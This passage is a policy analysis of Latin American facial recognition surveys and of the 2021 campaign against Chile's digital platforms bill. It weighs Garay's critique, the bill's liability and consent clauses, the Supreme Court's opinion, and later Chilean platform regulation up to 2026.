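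A fairer comparison would count active systems in the same nine countries in both years. With the figures in Brodersen's interview, this is possible only for Argentina, where the number rose from four to six. The Buenos Aires system had stopped in the meantime, so at least three systems must have been added. Ibarreche mentions new projects in Santa Fe, Mendoza and Quilmes.

There are also signs of real growth in Peru and Chile. Peru's only entry in 2021 was the commercial district in Lima, but Camacho Gutiérrez reports that in September 2025 the national police announced facial recognition for protests in the capital. In Chile, where the earlier transport scheme never went ahead, the transport ministry announced a new facial recognition pilot in 2025, according to Global Voices' *When surveillance becomes part of the landscape* (2026). Use has probably grown, but by much less than the jump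 from 38 to 83 suggests.

Ibarreche's team used the 2021 survey as a baseline, and it remains useful for that purpose. Camacho Gutiérrez also cites it, alongside the later study, as evidence that facial recognition in the region is poorly regulated and that governments introduce it without public consultation. Both citations come from Al Sur or one of its members, so they are weak evidence of wider influence. Amnesty International's 2026 report cites a different Al Sur study, from 2025.

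## The campaign against Chile's 2021 bill on digital platforms

Garay criticised Latin American governments for using facial recognition without a proper law, but he opposed the digital platforms bill (Boletín 14.561-19) that five Chilean senators introduced in September 2021. By April 2022 the bill had stalled without a debate in the full Senate. Garay accepted that protecting rights online often requires public policy, but he warned that a well-meant, badly written law can do more harm than the problems it is supposed to solve. The text of the bill supports most of his objections, though he did not discuss the clause that one of its drafters thought perhaps the most interesting.

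### The bill and the case for it

The bill's sponsors were Guido Girardi, Carolina Goic, Francisco Chahuán, Juan Antonio Coloma and Alfonso de Urresti. They belonged to five parties, from the Socialists to the right-wing UDI, and all sat on the Senate's committee on future challenges, science, technology and innovation.

*Proyecto de ley que regula las plataformas digitales*, by Senators Girardi, Goic and colleagues, argues that self-regulation has failed. The senators write that users can only accept or refuse the platforms' contracts, which let companies delete or alter posts for any reason. In their view, a company will censor an opinion if doing so is profitable. They also argue that people falsely accused online by an anonymous user may never clear their names, because only the platform can find out who the accuser is. They want companies to bear the burden of protecting children, since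 companies have the means to do so.

Carlos Amunátegui, a professor at the Universidad Católica, drafted the bill with Nathalie Walker and Isabel Cornejo. In his newspaper column *Proyecto de ley sobre plataformas digitales*, Amunátegui (2021) wrote that only an expert lawyer with time to spare could make sense of a platform's terms, so users' consent to them is a fiction. Article 13 would have bound users only to the essential and most obvious terms. The other terms would have bound only the company, unless a user chose to rely on them. The argument about consent is the strongest one for the bill because it does not depend on disputed claims about what social media does to people or to democracy.

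The drafters also thought that existing rights were weak in practice. *Regulación de plataformas digitales en Chile* (2022), a briefing by the media policy group Observacom for the German political foundation FES, quotes their replies to critics. Chileans could already ask for their personal data to be deleted, for example, but the drafters called the procedure cumbersome and ineffective.

The bill's other main rules were these:

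- Content: platforms had to be neutral towards the content they handled. They could not remove a consumer's post unless it was defamatory, threatening or criminal, or incited a crime. They could attach corrections to "manifestly false" information.
- Personal data: companies needed express, specific and informed consent to store, process or pass on a consumer's data. Consumers could have personal data that was circulating without their consent deleted simply by asking.
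- Automated decisions: users had a right to understandable reasons for decisions about them or their posts, to a hearing before the final decision and to an appeal in court. They could switch off the program that made the decisions if the platform could work without it. Companies also had to control bias and tell people when they were dealing with an algorithm or an AI.
- Liability: article 15 imposed strict liability, a duty to pay for harm even where there was no fault. A judge could double the damages if the company had broken the new law, and could temporarily block the platform if it did so systematically.

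### Garay's objections and the text

Garay complained that the senators had crammed a long list of unrelated subjects into ten pages and fifteen articles. In *Comentarios al proyecto de ley que regula las plataformas digitales* (2021), the Centro de Estudios en Derecho Informático, a law centre at the Universidad de Chile, counted at least ten, including consumer protection, childhood, free expression and monopoly. The centre pointed out that this range made it hard to identify the bill's central ideas, and Chile's constitution allows only amendments that relate directly to them. A broad law is not necessarily bad, since a single platform can infringe privacy, consumer rights and free expression at once. But the senators gave each subject only a few lines and did not explain how their rules would fit with a data protection bill already in the Senate.

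Garay also criticised the term "digital freedom of expression", the title of article 6. He argued that it could only mean a special kind of free expression, whereas United Nations resolutions treat the right as the same online and offline. This is a little unfair, because article 4 gives users at least the same rights online as offline. The more serious problem is that article 6 protects "digital consumers", whom the bill defines as natural persons, so a company could still have deleted the posts of an organisation such as Derechos Digitales. As FES notes, the constitution gives freedom of expression to everyone.

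Garay also said that the definition of a platform did not distinguish between Facebook, the tax authority's website and a personal blog. The bill defines a platform as any digital infrastructure that uses algorithms and people to create, organise and control a space where others can exchange information, goods or services. A blog with a comments section would probably count, but one without comments might not, because it offers little room for interaction. Garay's main point is correct, because the definition sets no minimum size. A chess forum would have had much the same duties as Facebook, and would not have been allowed to delete lawful posts about politics.

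Chile's Supreme Court, in an opinion the Senate had requested, *Informe de proyecto de ley que regula las plataformas de servicios digitales* (2022), found the definition too narrow as well, because it left out web hosts and domain registrars, which raise some of the same problems. The judges also thought the largest platforms should have extra duties.

Garay's most important objection was that article 15 contradicts article 6. If one user posts a false accusation about another, article 6 exempts the company from liability as long as it did not write the post and did not actually know that it was unlawful. Article 15, however, makes the company strictly liable for all the harm it causes to users, and the victim could argue that the platform caused harm by spreading the accusation. A judge could reconcile the two articles by applying article 15 only to the company's own conduct, such as a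 data leak, but the senators did not write that limit into the bill. Without it, a company could have had to pay for leaving up a doubtful post, or for taking down a post that turned out to be lawful.

The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' office for freedom of expression had concluded in 2013 that strict liability for online communication was incompatible with minimum standards of free expression. The Corte Suprema doubted strict liability for a different reason. It is easier to justify for exceptionally dangerous activities, and the judges could not see why running a platform was one. One judge disagreed with this part of the opinion because he thought article 15 was right to have questions of platforms' liability settled in Chile, though that reason supports Chilean jurisdiction rather than strict liability.

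Garay said that the doubled damages would introduce punitive damages, payments beyond the harm suffered, which Chilean law did not recognise. The judges agreed that these were punitive damages and said the idea needed careful examination. They also thought article 15 was too weak because it relied on individual users to sue. The prospect of extra money might encourage users, but they would have little information to prove a violation. The court recommended proportionate penalties and a public supervisor, as in the European Union's proposed Digital Services Act. Garay's article concentrates on the damage the bill could do and does not discuss whether anyone could have enforced it.

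The article also does not assess Amunátegui's clause on contract terms, or the rights to reasons and a hearing. The open letter against the bill does not discuss them either. The Corte Suprema doubted that a complaint to the platform would amount to due process, since the company would be judging its own case. Even so, Observacom wanted a new bill to include rules on fair contracts, due process and a right of defence. A narrower bill based on these ideas might have won over some critics.

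### How the campaign worked

Eight Chilean organisations, including Derechos Digitales and the national journalists' association, publicly criticised the bill around the start of October 2021. On 12 October, Derechos Digitales published its own article-by-article comments, *Comentarios al proyecto de ley que regula las plataformas digitales* (2021). It recommended that the committee move the rules on consumers and personal data into bills already before Congress, send the text to other Senate committees, and hear from the Inter-American rapporteur for freedom of expression.

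The open letter, which Derechos Digitales coordinated and published on 20 October, went further. It listed ten objections and asked Congress to drop the bill and start again with a transparent, open process for everyone with an interest. The signatories included:

- Daphne Keller, who ran a programme on platform regulation at Stanford;
- Sonia Livingstone, a specialist in children's rights online at the London School of Economics;
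- the writers Cory Doctorow and Evgeny Morozov;
- the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Article 19, Access Now and the Wikimedia Foundation.

The organisation published the letter in its own name, so Garay's part in writing it is unknown. But he signed a column for CIPER on 30 December with J. Carlos Lara and Michelle Bordachar, which had the phrase "more problems than solutions" in its title.

Girardi, the drafters and two other supporters replied that the critics invited the suspicion that they were "lobbyists disguised as activists". This is hard to believe of Doctorow and Morozov, both well-known critics of the technology industry, and Derechos Digitales named no technology company among its donors for the following year. But some of the bill's opponents did have an interest in the liability rules. The Wikimedia Foundation runs Wikipedia, and the Global Network Initiative (2021), which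 sent the senators its own letter of concern, includes technology companies as well as human rights groups. The critics' motives do not affect whether article 15 contradicts article 6.

The critics were also less independent of one another than one would think from the number of statements. Bordachar, for example, worked for Derechos Digitales and also worked on the law centre's comments. The most useful outside opinion came from Pedro Vaca, the Inter-American rapporteur, who told the committee in December that his office could not assess the original wording positively. Derechos Digitales had asked the senators to invite him, though they may have had other reasons for inviting him.

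### Warning signs for future laws

In the second half of his article, Garay describes three signs that a technology bill may be a bad one.

One motive is a desire to be first. Girardi wrote on Twitter that the bill would regulate cyberspace, "something that has never been regulated", although Chile already had laws on net neutrality and computer crime. Amunátegui claimed only that the bill was a pioneer in Latin America. Garay argues that lawmakers rarely have to start from nothing. His main example is a set of bills on "neurorights" from the same committee. He says their sponsors wrongly assumed that technologies that did not yet exist needed a new right, when stronger laws on personal data and discrimination would be enough.

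This preference for existing kinds of law is in tension with his work on facial recognition, where he complained that governments relied on rules written for other purposes. The two positions are compatible if a country has a strong general law on personal data, but Chile did not have one in 2022.

Garay objected to the committee's exclusion of people with experience of internet regulation, though not to the psychologists, philosophers and engineers it invited. The committee refused to hear Wikimedia Chile and a group called Optia, and the law centre also asked to speak without success. The bill had some expertise behind it, since Amunátegui had written a book on law and artificial intelligence, but according to Garay, practically everyone in Chile who had worked on internet regulation saw serious flaws in it.

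Garay also warns against basing laws on common sense or headlines. He says there is no solid proof that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica played an important part in the 2016 US election. He is similarly cautious about a leaked Facebook study in which three in ten girls said that Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. The study cannot show whether Instagram makes girls unhappy or unhappy girls have a worse time on it. He adds that the companies have long been reluctant to give independent researchers the data they need. This weakens the case for waiting for better evidence, because a company could delay regulation by withholding its data. A law that gave researchers access to the data would be one solution, though Garay does not propose it.

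### What Garay says about AI

Garay says the bill treats complex subjects too lightly, including AI and algorithmic decisions, but he does not assess its rules on either. He says specialists disagree about "algorithmic manipulation" and "internet addiction", which came up in debates on the bill. Girardi repeatedly raised a "transhumanist threat" and the end of Western society, and Garay calls their relevance mysterious.

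Garay uses Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that dwells on grand, unrealistic dangers of technology and neglects problems that are real, concrete and boring. He is equally critical of exaggerated hopes. In the early 2010s many people celebrated social networks as naturally democratic, and later many blamed them for the collapse of Western democracies. Garay thinks both views make it harder to understand what the technology does.

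These remarks are about how to make laws and come from a 2022 article about social media. Apart from his work on facial recognition, the article is Garay's only known signed text that touches on AI. He has no known published view on the risks of more advanced systems.

### Why the bill stopped

Garay linked the pause to the change of Congress in March 2022. Girardi, the bill's most vocal promoter, had left the Senate, and the committee had not yet elected a new chair when Garay was writing. In *Regulación de plataformas en Chile*, a policy brief for Derechos Digitales, Camacho (2026) says the bill stopped in April 2022, after the Supreme Court's opinion.

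Both accounts may be right. The change of Congress best explains the initial pause, while the court's criticism gave the new senators a good reason not to resume work on the bill. The Senate had asked for the court's opinion the day after the bill's introduction, before the campaign began, so the opinion was not a result of the campaign. Seven of the sixteen judges would have commented only on article 12, which concerned appeals to the courts.

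The campaign probably made the bill less attractive to revive, but there is no direct evidence of this, and neither Garay nor Camacho claims that it stopped the bill. In 2014, public anger led a deputy, Jorge Sabag, to withdraw a bill in less than 24 hours. It proposed fines and prison for people who attacked the dignity of the authorities on social media, and Sabag admitted that he had not read it. The sponsors of the platform bill did not withdraw theirs despite months of criticism. Chilean bills do not expire, so Congress could still take it up again.

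### The debate in 2026

Chile still has no single law on platforms. Congress has instead changed the law one subject at a time, which is roughly what Derechos Digitales recommended in 2021 for consumer rights and personal data. A 2022 reform gave rights to platform workers such as delivery riders and drivers. In December 2024 Chile adopted a data protection law modelled on the European Union's, after almost ten years in Congress. Camacho concedes that gaps remain, including the sharing of intimate images without consent and the exploitation of children online. The senators were therefore right that existing law did not address some harms, though their bill was a poor response.

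Chile has also tried something like the open process that the letter's signatories wanted, though only for disinformation. In 2023 the government set up an advisory commission of academics, fact-checkers and civil society members, including Lara. It made 72 recommendations, including that large social networks be open about how their automated moderation works and about their legal representation in Chile. The recommendations were not binding, and two years later the government had not carried out all of them.

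Camacho thinks the United States has made regulation harder by threatening tariffs to discourage other countries from regulating its technology companies. She says Chile now seems to prefer working through international forums.

The government does not think it needs a special law to deal with platforms' market power. *La vía chilena a la regulación de plataformas digitales* (Abarca Meza, 2026) reports that Chile told an OECD forum in October 2025 that its competition law was an adequate basis for dealing with the digital economy. The competition authority had several cases pending against Google, which it considered dominant in app stores for Android phones. The authority considered WhatsApp dominant in instant messaging, but closed its investigation for lack of evidence of anticompetitive conduct. Competition law can limit what a dominant company does to its rivals and customers, but it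 does not give users a general right to know why a platform removed their posts.
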